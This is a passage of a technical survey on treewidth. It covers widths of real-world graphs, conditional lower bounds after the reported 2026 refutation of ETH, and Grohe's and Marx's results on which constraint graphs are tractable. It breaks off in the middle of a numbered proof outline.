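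Thorup's bound is 3 for Algol and Pascal, according to *On the Tree Width of Ada Programs*, and 6 for C. *Series-Parallel-Loop Decompositions of Control-flow Graphs* (Cai, Goharshady and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work found a width of 7 is possible in some variants of C. Each label that a goto can jump to may add 1 to the width. But widths above 3 are very rare in real programs, according to *lospre in linear time* (2020).

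Compilers assign a program's variables to a processor's registers so that no two variables in use at the same time share one. This is a graph-colouring problem, and NP-hard in general. Cai and colleagues build their decomposition directly from the program's syntax and solve the problem exactly for up to 20 registers. Earlier exact methods could handle only 8, fewer than the 16 in common x86 processors. The improvement is possible because many graphs of small treewidth can't be the control-flow graph of any program. For example, a complete graph on six vertices has treewidth only 5, but it can't be a control-flow graph because each statement in one leads to at most two others.

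Molecules and database queries also usually have low treewidth. Bodlaender reports a study of 9,712 chemical compounds in which all but one had treewidth at most 3, and the exception had treewidth 4. Maniu and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 15 million queries in which almost all had treewidth 1, fewer than 0.003% had treewidth 2, and one had treewidth 3.

Figures for constraint problems and probabilistic inference are harder to find. Bodlaender remarks that many Bayesian networks seem to have small treewidth in practice, but gives no numbers. For industrial satisfiability problems, which come from tasks such as checking hardware, we can at least say that long clauses make the treewidth large. A clause with 50 different variables raises it to at least 49, even though the clause excludes only one of the 2^50 combinations of their values.

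### Roads, social networks and the web

Large networks that grew without a common plan tend to have much larger treewidths. In the following table, the figures for molecules and proteins are the exact largest treewidths in each collection, taken from *A Separator-based Algorithm for the Graph Edit Distance Problem* (2026). The upper bounds for roads come from *Faster and Better Nested Dissection Orders for Customizable Contraction Hierarchies* (2019), and the rest come from Maniu and colleagues.

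| Graph | Vertices | Treewidth at least | Treewidth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,337 molecules | up to 417 | 4 | 4 |
| 600 proteins | up to 126 | 8 | 8 |
| US power grid | 4,941 | 10 | 18 |
| Royal family tree | 3,007 | 11 | 24 |
| Roads of Colorado | 436,000 | – | 85 |
| Roads of California and Nevada | 1.9 million | – | 132 |
| Roads of the USA | 24 million | – | 310 |
| Roads of Western Europe | 18 million | – | 447 |
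| Yeast biology network | 2,284 | 54 | 255 |
| Part of Facebook | 4,039 | 142 | 247 |
| Enron emails | 36,692 | 257 | 1,989 |
| Google web graph | 875,713 | 621 | 17,571 |
| LiveJournal social network | 4.0 million | 360 | 919,532 |

The power grid is narrow enough for the methods of the earlier sections, since a table with one entry for each subset of 19 vertices has about 524,000 entries. Those methods are ruled out for the Facebook graph, because its lower bound implies that every decomposition has a bag of at least 143 vertices, and a table of all that bag's subsets would have at least about 10^43 entries. The upper bounds for the largest social networks are less informative, because the heuristic may have missed a narrower decomposition. For LiveJournal, the program ran out of time before completing the decomposition.

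The royal family tree is wider than its name suggests because cousins marry, which creates cycles.

The road networks fall in between. The cube roots of their vertex counts, in the order of the table, are about 76, 124, 288 and 262. The upper bounds on treewidth are close to these numbers except in Western Europe. *A well-separated pair decomposition for low density graphs* (2024) reports experiments which suggest that the treewidth of road networks grows at least as fast as the cube root of their size. If so, treewidth will keep increasing as maps get larger, but slowly.

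Shortest routes can be found at width 132 without a table of all subsets, which would be too large to compute. For a part of the map with 132 boundary vertices, the 8,646 shortest distances between pairs of them are enough. The route planner in the nested-dissection study uses its elimination order in a similar way. After preprocessing, it finds the distance between two random points in the USA in about 0.12 milliseconds.

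Maniu and colleagues also tried stopping the elimination early. Many networks have a dense core surrounded by a fringe that is almost a tree. A program can remove the fringe with small bags, summarise its effect on the core, and use another method for the core. For the infrastructure networks, the remaining core could have as little as 10% of the original edges. For social networks, continuing to large widths could add so many edges that the core became hundreds of times larger than the original graph. Stopping at a width between 5 and 10 often still removed a significant part of the graph.

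### Sparse graphs without any structure

Road maps have few edges per vertex, but so do many graphs with far larger treewidth. The simplest example is a random graph in which each pair of vertices has an edge with the same small probability. If the average number of neighbours stays fixed at a value above 1, the treewidth grows in proportion to the number of vertices, as *Tensor Contraction with ZX Calculus, a Graph-Theoretic Approach* (2026) notes. Every graph of small treewidth has a small separator that divides it into pieces of at most half its size, and these random graphs have no such separator. On random graphs with 10,000 vertices, Maniu and colleagues found low widths only when the average number of neighbours was at most slightly above 1.

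In 2006, the best upper bound on the pathwidth of a graph with n vertices, each with at most three neighbours, was about n/6. Gaspers (2026), in *Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian Sweeps and Faster Exponential Algorithms*, lowered it to about 0.1398n. These bounds also hold for treewidth, which is never larger than pathwidth, and they leave out terms that become negligible as n grows. With at most four neighbours per vertex, the new bound is 0.2458n instead of n/3, and for any graph with m edges it is 7m/48.

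The older proof cut the graph into two halves with few edges between them. Gaspers instead gives each vertex a random number, calculated so that neighbours tend to have similar numbers. A threshold then moves from the lowest number to the highest, and each bag consists essentially of the vertices above the threshold that have a neighbour below it. Since neighbours tend to have similar numbers, few edges cross the threshold at any one time, so the bags stay relatively small. A polynomial-time version replaces the random choices with calculated ones.

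These decompositions are still useful for problems of moderate size. Suppose 240 constraints each involve two yes/no variables, and we want to satisfy as many as possible. If we ignore the smaller terms, the bound 7m/48 gives a width of 35. Dynamic programming then takes a few tens of billions of steps for each bag, which is a lot but feasible.

For large n, such widths are too large to be useful, and a better method of decomposition can't help much, because nearly all random graphs with exactly three neighbours per vertex have pathwidth at least about 0.1033n. For 1.9 million vertices, that bound is roughly 196,000. The road network of California and Nevada has about as many vertices and fewer edges, but it has a tree decomposition of width 132.

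## How fast the cost must grow with treewidth

The table for independent set has 2^(k+1) entries, but an algorithm might need fewer steps if it doesn't fill in the whole table, just as Cut and Count finds Hamiltonian cycles without a table of all pairings. Even a slightly smaller base would help, since at width 20, lowering the base for dominating set from 3 to 2.5 would reduce the number of combinations from 3.5 billion to 91 million.

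Nobody can yet prove that such improvements are impossible, because a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Researchers instead prove conditional lower bounds, which show that a faster algorithm for graphs of small treewidth would also give a faster algorithm for some other problem, where many attempts to find one have failed. In October 2026, the assumption behind most of these bounds turned out to be false.

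### Lower bounds from satisfiability

The satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every clause in a given list is true. A clause is a statement such as "p or not q or r". Trying all assignments takes about 2^n steps. In r-SAT, each clause has at most r literals, which are variables or their negations.

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999, which states that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn). The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) states that for every ε > 0 there is a clause length r such that no algorithm solves r-SAT in time 2^((1−ε)n), which would make exhaustive search nearly optimal for long clauses.

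In 2011, Daniel Lokshtanov, Dániel Marx and Saket Saurabh showed that the known bases are optimal if SETH holds. In that case, for any ε > 0, no algorithm solves independent set in time (2 − ε)^k times a polynomial, dominating set in time (3 − ε)^k times a polynomial, or q-colouring with at least three colours in time (q − ε)^k times a polynomial.

For independent set, the proof turns a formula with n variables into a graph whose treewidth is only slightly greater than n. Each variable becomes a long path, which we divide into consecutive pairs of vertices. The construction forces a largest independent set to contain exactly one vertex of each pair. The first vertex of a pair means "true" and the second means "false". If the set contains the second vertex of one pair, it can't contain the first vertex of the next, because the two are neighbours. The value can therefore change from true to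 false along a path, but not back to true.

The n paths run side by side, with a small group of extra vertices for each clause placed along them. A group can contribute its full number of vertices to the independent set only if one of the clause's literals is true at that point. The construction repeats the whole list of clauses n + 1 times. Since the paths switch at most n times in total, at least one copy of the list contains no switch and tests a single consistent assignment. To decompose this graph, we sweep along all the paths at once, keeping one vertex of each path in the bag together with a few vertices of the current group. The width is n plus a small constant, regardless of the number or length of the clauses, so an algorithm that takes time (2 − ε)^k would solve SAT in about (2 − ε)^n.

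Barış Can Esmer, Jacob Focke and others showed in 2024 that such long graphs are not needed. Their graphs consist of one block of k vertices and many pieces of constant size, each adjacent to a constant number of vertices in the block. Under SETH, the bases 2 for independent set and q for q-colouring are optimal even on these graphs. For dominating set, they could rule out only bases below 2. The whole running time seemed to come from having k undecided vertices in one place.

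### The refutation of ETH

On 26 October 2026, in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company announced that ETH is false. The proof is an algorithm. According to *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026), OpenAI dated its preprint 17 October and revised it on 25 October. For every fixed clause length r, the algorithm solves r-SAT in time

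2^O(n log log n / √log n)

times a polynomial, and it even counts the satisfying assignments. If the number of clauses is at most proportional to n, the exponent improves to O(n / √log n). Since log log n / √log n tends to zero, the exponent eventually falls below cn for every constant c > 0, which contradicts ETH. SETH implies ETH, so it is false too.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared on 27 October. An internal Claude model had found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, without human input, while writing 14 million tokens. Both companies also formalized their results in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes. Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what was intended, so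 Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked OpenAI's statement and found that it correctly expresses a subexponential bound. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon wrote simpler proofs, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported another simplification on 28 November.

The algorithm contracts a network of small tables, and it beats exhaustive search only on inputs too large for any computer to store. Even in theory, it does not directly speed up the methods for small treewidth, because its saving applies to the number of variables n and not to the width k. For a formula with a million variables and treewidth 30, eliminating the variables one at a time takes roughly 10^15 steps, while an algorithm that divided the exponent n by a thousand would still take 2^1000 steps.

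The new algorithm does, however, apply to the block graphs of Can Esmer and his co-authors. For q-colouring, we can write the colour of each vertex in the block as a few bits. Each small piece forbids certain combinations of a constant number of bits, and we can write each forbidden combination as one clause of bounded length. The result is an r-SAT formula with a fixed r and a number of variables proportional to k, which the new algorithm solves in time 2^o(k) times a polynomial. Base q is therefore not optimal on these graphs. If q-colouring needs q^k steps at treewidth k, the difficulty must come from something the block graphs lack, such as long chains that link many boundary vertices at once.

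### What the Satisfiability Hypothesis still gives

Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt had proposed a weaker assumption in 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which states that no algorithm solves SAT on inputs of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0. Brunner and colleagues proved that SH is equivalent to Weak ETH, which is the same statement for 3-SAT with the number of variables n in place of L. The new algorithms do not refute SH, because they divide the exponent n by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, and refuting SH would require dividing it by a fixed power such as n^0.01. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) derives the refutation of the stronger assumption in another way, and it does not refute Weak ETH either.

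Brunner and colleagues also give a general rule for turning old proofs into bounds under SH. Let s be the number of variables plus the number of clauses in a 3-SAT formula. Suppose a polynomial-time construction turns the formula into an instance of a graph problem, and the graph's treewidth k is at most about s^b. An algorithm that solves the graph problem in time 2^(k^(1/b−ε)) would solve 3-SAT in about 2^(s^(1−bε)), which contradicts SH. The standard constructions for independent set and 3-colouring produce graphs with O(s) vertices, and treewidth is smaller than the number of vertices, so b = 1. SH therefore excludes running times such as 2^(k^0.99) for both problems.

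The rule also rescues part of Bonnet's lower bound for computing treewidth itself, since SH still excludes 2^(n^(1−ε)) on graphs with n vertices.

But SH does not rule out savings of logarithmic factors in the exponent. It allows an algorithm that takes 2^(k/log k) steps. At k = 64, with logarithms to base 2, that would be about 1,600 steps instead of 2^64, so SH is little help in judging whether width 64 is out of reach.

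A lower bound can also state what a faster algorithm would imply, without naming a hypothesis, so that readers can judge how surprising such an algorithm would be. In *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT*, Bilyk, Munduzbaev and colleagues (2026) look for a set of k variables such that, however we fix their values, the remaining formula has no cycles in the graph that joins each clause to its variables. Their algorithm takes time doubly exponential in k and linear in the size of the formula. They proved that an algorithm with a better than doubly exponential dependence on k would let us solve 3-SAT in time 2^o(n/log n). This would once have refuted ETH, and now it would beat the record set by OpenAI and Anthropic.

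### Lower bounds from FPT ≠ W[1]

Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, derives many of the ETH bounds from the older assumption FPT ≠ W[1], extending an idea that Liming Cai and David Juedes used in 2003. ETH was popular partly because FPT ≠ W[1] looked too coarse to distinguish running times such as 2^√k and 2^k. Pilipczuk (2017), in *ETH and SETH lower bounds*, gave this as a reason for needing stronger hypotheses.

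Suppose that some algorithm solves independent set in time 2^h(k) times a polynomial, where h grows more slowly than k. We want to use it to find a clique of s vertices in a graph with N vertices, in time f(s) times a fixed power of N. That would contradict FPT ≠ W[1]. The argument runs as follows:

1. Number the vertices of the graph in binary. One vertex then needs about log₂ N bits, and a choice of s vertices needs s · log₂ N bits. With a million vertices and s = 5, this is 100 bits.
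2. Treat the bits as variables and write a SAT formula that says the chosen vertices form a clique. For any two of the s positions and any two vertices that are equal or not neighbours, one clause forbids choosing those vertices in those positions. In the example, these clauses have up to 40 literals each, and there may be trillions of them, but their number is polynomial in N.
3. Turn the formula into an independent set problem. The construction with parallel paths gives a graph of treewidth k ≈ s · log₂ N, or about 100 in the example. (Molter relies on other published constructions, for which the width is at most log₂ N times some function of s.)
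4. Run the supposed algorithm. Since h grows more slowly than k, there is a cutoff beyond which h(k) is at most k/s. If k is beyond the cutoff, then h(k) is at most about log₂ N, and the factor 2^h(k) is at most about N.
5. If k is below the cutoff, then 2^h(k) is bounded by a number that depends only on s, because the cutoff itself depends only on s.

In both cases the total time is at most f(s) times a fixed power of N. For example, h(k) = k/log₂ k is at most k/5 for all k ≥ 32. At k = 100, the factor 2^h(k) is about 34,000, well below a million. A factor of 2^k would be about 10^30, which is no better than trying every choice of five vertices.

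The definition of fixed-parameter tractability requires f to be computable, so step 5 works only if a program can compute the cutoff from s. Molter's bounds therefore exclude only savings with computable cutoffs. Chen, Eickmeyer and Flum had already distinguished several versions of ETH in a similar way in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Parameterized Clique Problem*. The restriction matters little in practice, because any ordinary formula for a running time, such as 2^(k/log k), has a computable cutoff.

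If FPT ≠ W[1], this argument rules out an algorithm for independent set that takes 2^o(k) steps, but it is compatible with one that takes c^k steps for any constant c > 1. For example, 1.01^k steps would give a factor of about N^(0.014s) in step 4, and the exponent would still grow with s.

The exponent is larger for chromatic number, the smallest number of colours a graph needs. A graph of treewidth k never needs more than k + 1 colours, because we can repeatedly remove a vertex with at most k neighbours, then colour the vertices in reverse order. The usual table thus has at most (k + 1)^(k+1) entries, which is 2^O(k log k). Molter shows that this exponent is optimal up to constant factors. In step 3, a vertex with q possible colours can store log₂ q bits instead of one, so the same information fits into fewer vertices. Molter lets q grow roughly like √log N. A clique of q vertices fixes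 which colour is which and is small enough not to affect the bound. The treewidth is then about log N / log log N times a function of s, and k log k is at most log N times a function of s. By the same reasoning as before, an algorithm running in time 2^o(k log k) would make the clique problem fixed-parameter tractable.

The many recovered bounds include ones that rule out 2^o(k) for dominating set, for q-colouring with any fixed q of at least 3, and for feedback vertex set, which asks for the fewest vertices whose removal leaves no cycles. Molter also gives new proofs that rule out 2^o(k log k) for packing disjoint cycles and for connecting given pairs of vertices by disjoint paths. This explains why Cygan and colleagues could not extend Cut and Count to cycle packing, which has no single-exponential algorithm if FPT ≠ W[1].

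Molter's argument gives a weaker lower bound than the earlier one from ETH for computing chromatic number in terms of p, the size of the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge. ETH rules out running times of 2^o(p log p), whereas Molter's argument rules out only 2^O(p). An algorithm that runs in time 2^(p√log p) would therefore contradict the earlier bound but not Molter's.

### The k × k Clique Hypothesis

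In late October 2026, Stefan Szeider proposed another replacement for ETH, the k × k Clique Hypothesis. In the k × k Clique problem, the vertices of a graph are arranged in k rows of k, where k is no longer a treewidth, and the task is to find a clique with one vertex in each row. There are k^k = 2^(k log₂ k) ways to choose one vertex from each row, or ten billion for k = 10. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves the problem in time 2^o(k log k).

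ETH implies this, but SH does not. The known construction turns a 3-SAT formula of size s into a grid whose side k is about s/log s. Brunner and colleagues explain that an algorithm for the grid problem running in time 2^O(k) would therefore solve 3-SAT in time 2^O(s/log s), which SH permits.

The new 3-SAT algorithms do not refute the hypothesis either. A formula needs only k log₂ k variables if each row gets log₂ k bits to name its vertex, but its clauses then get longer as k grows. Splitting them into short clauses adds so many variables that nothing is gained. Molter reports that the method behind OpenAI's algorithm does help in one special case, when only a few pairs of rows contain vertices that are not neighbours.

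Szeider's hypothesis recovers the k log k exponents for cycle packing and disjoint paths without the restriction to computable cutoffs. It also implies FPT ≠ W[1], so it is the riskier assumption. The case for it is weak, because the hypothesis is mostly a consequence of ETH, assumed without ETH itself. It did pass one early test, when Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Or Zamir found a faster algorithm for fixed-size cliques in November 2026. On k × k grids, that algorithm improves only the constant in the exponent.

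### The exact bases

None of these assumptions is strong enough to rule out an improvement from 2^k to 1.9^k. To show that a base is optimal, we need a problem for which exhaustive search seems nearly optimal, as it did for r-SAT under SETH.

One candidate is SAT with clauses of any length. Marek Cygan and others had hypothesized that no algorithm solves it in time 2^((1−ε)n) times a polynomial in the number of clauses. Brunner and colleagues report that this hypothesis is still open. The new algorithms need a fixed clause length, and shortening the clauses creates too many variables. Splitting a clause with 50 literals into clauses of three literals adds 47 variables, so a formula with 100 variables and 10,000 such clauses would grow to 470,100 variables. Even a very large saving in the exponent would then leave far more than 2^100 steps.

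Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh did not need the limit on clause length. Their bases 2, 3 and q depend only on the assumption that no algorithm solves SAT with clauses of any length in time (2 − ε)^n. The result about block graphs did need the limit, because a piece of constant size with a constant number of neighbours in the block cannot test a long clause.

For many other problems, long clauses are a poor starting point. Brunner and colleagues point out that a proof usually needs to reduce the number of clauses to keep the constructed instance small, and no method is known for doing this when the clauses are long. Lower bounds in terms of treewidth avoid this problem because additional clauses only lengthen the graph.

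Lampis formulates versions of SETH directly in terms of width. The treewidth version (tw-SETH) is the hypothesis that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time (2 − ε)^k times a polynomial, where k is the treewidth of the constraint graph. The pathwidth version (pw-SETH) replaces treewidth with pathwidth. Splitting the long clauses of a formula with n variables, as above, gives each clause a chain of new variables. A bag holding all n original variables and two neighbouring new ones can sweep through the clauses one after another, so the pathwidth is at most n + 1, however many variables are added. An algorithm for 3-SAT with base 2 − ε in the pathwidth would therefore refute SETH, but both width hypotheses can be true even if SETH is false.

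Pathwidth is never smaller than treewidth, so pw-SETH implies tw-SETH, and tw-SETH is the safer assumption. The advantage of pw-SETH is that Lampis proved it equivalent to many statements about other problems. One of these is that no algorithm solves dominating set in time (3 − ε)^p on graphs of pathwidth p. An algorithm with a smaller base for any one of these problems would therefore give one for all of them.

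### Orthogonal vectors and k-SUM

Two further problems could support these hypotheses, but both are close to conjectures that have recently fallen. The orthogonal vectors problem gives r lists of N vectors whose entries are 0 or 1. It asks for one vector from each list such that in every coordinate at least one of the chosen vectors has a 0. Trying all combinations takes about N^r steps, and the hypothesis is that no algorithm improves the exponent r by a constant. (Most papers write k for the number of lists.)

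The hypothesis about long clauses implies the orthogonal vectors hypothesis, which in turn implies pw-SETH. For the first implication, a SAT formula's variables are divided into r groups, and all N = 2^(n/r) assignments of each group are listed as vectors. Each vector has one coordinate per clause, which is 0 if the assignment satisfies the clause and 1 otherwise. Choosing one vector from each list so that every coordinate is 0 in at least one of them gives a satisfying assignment, so any improvement on N^r for orthogonal vectors improves on 2^n for SAT. For the second implication, r · log₂ N bits are enough to name one vector from each list, and a 3-SAT formula can check the coordinates one after another with a pathwidth only slightly above that number. Refuting pw-SETH would therefore refute the orthogonal vectors hypothesis for large r.

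In this form, the hypothesis still stands as long as nobody has refuted the hypothesis about long clauses. A stronger form, for vectors with only slightly more than log N coordinates, followed from SETH and lost that support when SETH failed. Computational Complexity stresses that this does not make SETH's consequences false. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) offers some evidence that does not depend on any hypothesis, but only for circuits with a fixed number of layers, which are much weaker than general algorithms.

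The k-SUM problem is to decide whether k of N given integers add up to zero. For even k, the standard algorithm computes all sums of k/2 of the integers and looks for two that cancel, which takes about N^(k/2) steps. Lampis proved that an algorithm for 3-SAT that takes time (2 − ε)^treewidth would give a randomized algorithm that solves k-SUM in time N^((1−δ)k/2) for some δ > 0 and all sufficiently large k. If the standard algorithm for k-SUM is nearly optimal for large k, then tw-SETH is true, and the bases in the known running times for independent set and q-colouring are optimal.

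Lower bounds can no longer assume the k = 3 case of the k-SUM hypothesis. That case is the old conjecture, stated in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), that no algorithm solves 3SUM in time N^(2−ε) for any fixed ε > 0. An internal Anthropic model found a proof that this conjecture is false. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), which gives an exponent of 1.9992. The usual k-SUM hypothesis covers every k from 3 upwards, so it is false as stated.

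Lampis needs the hypothesis only for large k, where the new algorithm does not help. To apply the algorithm to k-SUM, we could form all sums of k/3 of the integers, which gives lists of about N^(k/3) numbers, and look for three that add to zero. This takes about N^(0.666k) steps, more than the standard algorithm's N^(k/2). The approach would be faster only with a 3SUM algorithm whose exponent is below 1.5. The hypothesis for large k therefore seems to have survived, though a different idea could still refute it.

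Several related hypotheses that researchers had trusted for years were disproved within about two months. All were claims that a simple algorithm is nearly optimal. For example, *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) showed in November that *hypercliques*, which are cliques in structures whose edges join three or more vertices, can be found faster than by exhaustive search. The exact bases rest on claims of the same kind, so it is safer to treat 2, 3 and q as the best bases known than as the best possible. The bounds from FPT ≠ W[1] seem more secure, since beating them would require an algorithm for cliques whose exponent does not grow with the size of the clique.

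The table lists the main bounds with their earlier and current assumptions. Here k is the treewidth, except in the name of a hypothesis, and every running time may include a polynomial factor.

| Excluded running time | Premise until October 2026 | Present premise |
|---|---|---|
| Independent set in 2^O(k^(1−ε)) | ETH | SH |
| Independent set in 2^o(k) | ETH | FPT ≠ W[1], for savings with computable cutoffs |
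| Chromatic number in 2^o(k log k) | ETH | FPT ≠ W[1], for savings with computable cutoffs |
| Cycle packing in 2^o(k log k) | ETH | k × k Clique Hypothesis, or FPT ≠ W[1] for savings with computable cutoffs |
| Independent set in (2 − ε)^k | SETH | Hypothesis on SAT with long clauses, tw-SETH, or k-SUM for large k |
| q-colouring in (q − ε)^k | SETH | Hypothesis on SAT with long clauses, tw-SETH, or k-SUM for large k |
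| Dominating set in (3 − ε)^k | SETH | Hypothesis on SAT with long clauses, or pw-SETH |
| q-colouring in (q − ε)^k on graphs with one block of k vertices and small pieces | SETH | None, since a faster algorithm now exists |
| Computing the treewidth of a graph with n vertices in 2^o(n) | ETH | None for this bound, but SH excludes 2^O(n^(1−ε)) |

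## Whether anything other than small treewidth could make a constraint graph easy

Let N be the size of a constraint problem, including the lists of allowed combinations. If its constraint graph has treewidth k, eliminating variables in a good order solves the problem in time N^O(k), which is polynomial for any fixed k. Some other property of the graph might also make problems easy, even when the treewidth is large. For example, the graph might be planar, meaning that one can draw it without crossing edges, or every vertex might have only a few neighbours.

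In *Can You Beat Treewidth?*, Marx (2010) frames the question in terms of classes of graphs, such as the class of all square grids. A class is tractable if a single polynomial-time algorithm solves every problem whose constraint graph belongs to it, whatever the constraints are. Only infinite classes are interesting, because a single graph has a fixed number of vertices v, so trying every assignment takes polynomial time, N^O(v).

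Martin Grohe proved in 2007 that no other property of the graph is enough. If each constraint involves at most a fixed number of variables, a class is tractable exactly when some number bounds the treewidth of all its graphs. (This assumes FPT ≠ W[1] and a class whose members a program can list.)

The theorem is about the worst choice of constraints. Grids are hard as a class because no polynomial-time algorithm solves the problem for every choice of constraints on them. A particular problem on a large grid can still be trivial, for example if every constraint allows every combination. So large treewidth shows only that the graph alone cannot guarantee an easy problem, not that a particular problem is hard.

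### Every wide graph contains a large grid

The proof uses the grid theorem of Robertson and Seymour. For every s, every graph of large enough treewidth has the s × s grid as a minor. Conversely, a graph with such a minor has treewidth at least s, so a class has unbounded treewidth exactly when its graphs contain arbitrarily large grids as minors.

The early bounds on how much treewidth guarantees an s × s grid minor were enormous. Marx quotes one of s^(4s²(s+2)), which is about 10^86 for a 3 × 3 grid. In 2013, Chandra Chekuri and Julia Chuzhoy proved that a fixed power of s is enough, with an exponent of 98, ignoring logarithmic factors. Chuzhoy lowered the exponent to 36 and then to 19, and in 2019 Chuzhoy and Zihan Tan lowered it to 9.

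In general graphs, the treewidth needed to guarantee an s × s grid minor grows at least as fast as s². Sparse random graphs with v vertices can have treewidth proportional to v, but an s × s grid minor needs at least s² vertices, so s is at most √v. In planar graphs, treewidth proportional to s is enough to guarantee an s × s grid minor.

### Finding a clique by solving a grid

Suppose we want to find a clique of s vertices in a graph with n vertices. We can express this as a constraint problem on an s × s grid, with one variable per cell. The value of each cell is a pair (u, v) of vertices of the graph, subject to these constraints:

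- on the diagonal of the grid, u and v are the same vertex;
- off the diagonal, u and v are neighbours in the graph;
- two cells next to each other in a row have the same u;
- two cells next to each other in a column have the same v.

If p, q and r form a triangle, for example, the 3 × 3 grid has this solution:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | (p, p) | (p, q) | (p, r) |
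| Row 2 | (q, p) | (q, q) | (q, r) |
| Row 3 | (r, p) | (r, q) | (r, r) |

Conversely, every solution gives a clique. All cells in row i share a first vertex, and all cells in column i share a second vertex. The diagonal cell forces these two to be the same vertex, uᵢ. The cell in row i and column j then requires uᵢ and uⱼ to be neighbours. Each constraint involves at most two adjacent cells, although the clique problem compares every vertex with every other. The grid is planar and no cell has more than four neighbours, so neither property makes a class tractable.

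The same problem can be encoded on any graph G that has the grid as a minor. Each cell of the grid corresponds to a connected group of vertices in G. We require the vertices in a group to have equal values, put the grid's constraints on edges between the groups of neighbouring cells, and allow every pair of values on all other edges.

Suppose that a class has unbounded treewidth but a polynomial-time algorithm solves all its constraint problems. To find a clique of s vertices, we search the class for a graph with an s × s grid minor. The grid theorem guarantees that one exists, and the search time depends only on s. We then encode the clique problem as a constraint problem on that graph and run the algorithm. The total time is f(s) times a fixed power of n, which contradicts the assumption that FPT ≠ W[1]. Because f can grow arbitrarily fast, even the enormous early bounds for the grid theorem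 were enough for this proof.

The argument still works if the assumed algorithm's running time includes an extra factor that depends in any way on the constraint graph. Marx concludes that fixed-parameter tractability gives no more power here than polynomial time.

P ≠ NP would not be a natural assumption for this theorem, because some classes of graphs seem to give problems that are neither tractable nor NP-complete. One example is the class of grids of side s, each with 2^s isolated vertices added. The treewidth is about the logarithm of the number of vertices, so instances of size N take time at most N^O(log N). This bound is more than polynomial, but far less than NP-complete problems are expected to need.

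The proof also needs domains that grow with the input, since a cell can have up to n² values. With yes/no variables, a graph with v vertices and treewidth log₂ v needs tables of only about 2v entries, so a class of such graphs is tractable even though its treewidth is unbounded. The limit on the number of variables per constraint matters too. A single constraint on all the variables makes the constraint graph complete, but if the input lists the allowed combinations, checking that the list is not empty solves the problem.

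### Wide graphs that fold

So far, each edge could have a different constraint. In many problems, including graph colouring and some database queries, the same relation applies to many edges, and a graph with large treewidth can then be easy.

Suppose we must label the cells of an s × s grid with vertices of some graph H, so that adjacent cells receive neighbours in H. If H has an edge between x and y, we can colour the grid like a chessboard and put x on the white cells and y on the black ones. If H has no edges, there is no solution. The grid has treewidth s, but we can solve the problem just by checking whether H has an edge.

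A homomorphism is a map from the vertices of one graph to those of another that takes neighbours to neighbours. The core of a graph is its smallest subgraph to which the whole graph has a homomorphism. If a grid is coloured like a chessboard, mapping every white cell to one end of an edge and every black cell to the other is a homomorphism, so the core of the grid is a single edge, which has treewidth 1. A complete graph is its own core, because any map onto a smaller part would send two neighbours to the same vertex, which would have to be its own neighbour.

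If the constraints use several relations, the map must preserve each of them. When one relation constrains horizontal neighbours and another constrains vertical neighbours, the grid still folds, but only onto a 2 × 2 square. When every edge has its own relation, no graph can fold, so the core is the whole graph. Cores are therefore irrelevant when the constraints are arbitrary.

Grohe's theorem in its full form covers all these cases. It restricts the pattern, meaning which variables share a relation, but allows any relations. If each relation involves a bounded number of variables, a class of patterns is tractable exactly when the treewidth of their cores is bounded, again assuming FPT ≠ W[1].

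"Tractable" here refers to deciding whether a solution exists. If the cores have treewidth at most k, checking consistency among small sets of variables decides this correctly without finding the core, but Marx points out that it does not produce a solution. The usual way to find one, fixing one variable at a time and repeating the check, can fail because a fixed variable can no longer be mapped freely onto the others.

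### How fast the exponent must grow

Grohe's theorem rules out a constant exponent in the running time for classes of unbounded treewidth, but it doesn't rule out an exponent that grows slowly with k. Some class might have an algorithm that runs in time N^(log k), which for k = 1,000 is about N^10 instead of N^1000, taking logarithms to base 2.

Marx's main theorem showed that, assuming ETH, only small treewidth can make a constraint graph easy. For any class of graphs with unbounded treewidth, no algorithm can solve problems with constraints on pairs of variables in time f(G) · N^o(k/log k), where G is the constraint graph, k is its treewidth and f is any function. The ordinary method, whose exponent is proportional to k, would therefore be optimal up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. Marx conjectured that this factor could be removed.

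The grid theorem alone is too weak to prove that problems on graphs of treewidth k require an exponent larger than O(√k). Such a graph may contain only grids of side √k or less, and a problem on a grid of that side can be solved in time N^O(√k).

Marx instead lets the groups that represent the hard problem's variables overlap. A vertex of G can belong to up to q groups, rather than at most one as in a minor, and its value records the values of all the variables they represent. Putting every variable on the same vertex would always work, but q would then be as large as the whole problem. Marx showed that on a graph of treewidth k, a q of about (m log k)/k is enough for a sufficiently large problem with m constraints. The proof takes a set of vertices that no small separator splits evenly and connects all pairs of them by paths, without too many paths passing through any one vertex.

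Curticapean (2024), in *Can You Link Up With Treewidth?*, gives a simpler proof based on a quantity called linkage capacity. Roughly speaking, it measures how many pairs of points in a graph can communicate at once. If each vertex can carry q messages, and the graph can deliver about γq messages whatever the pairing of senders and receivers, then its linkage capacity is about γ. The lower bound follows in these steps:

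1. Turn a 3-SAT formula with m clauses into a constraint problem with O(m) variables of at most three values each, in which every variable has only a few constraints. (Variables that occur often are split into copies that must be equal.)
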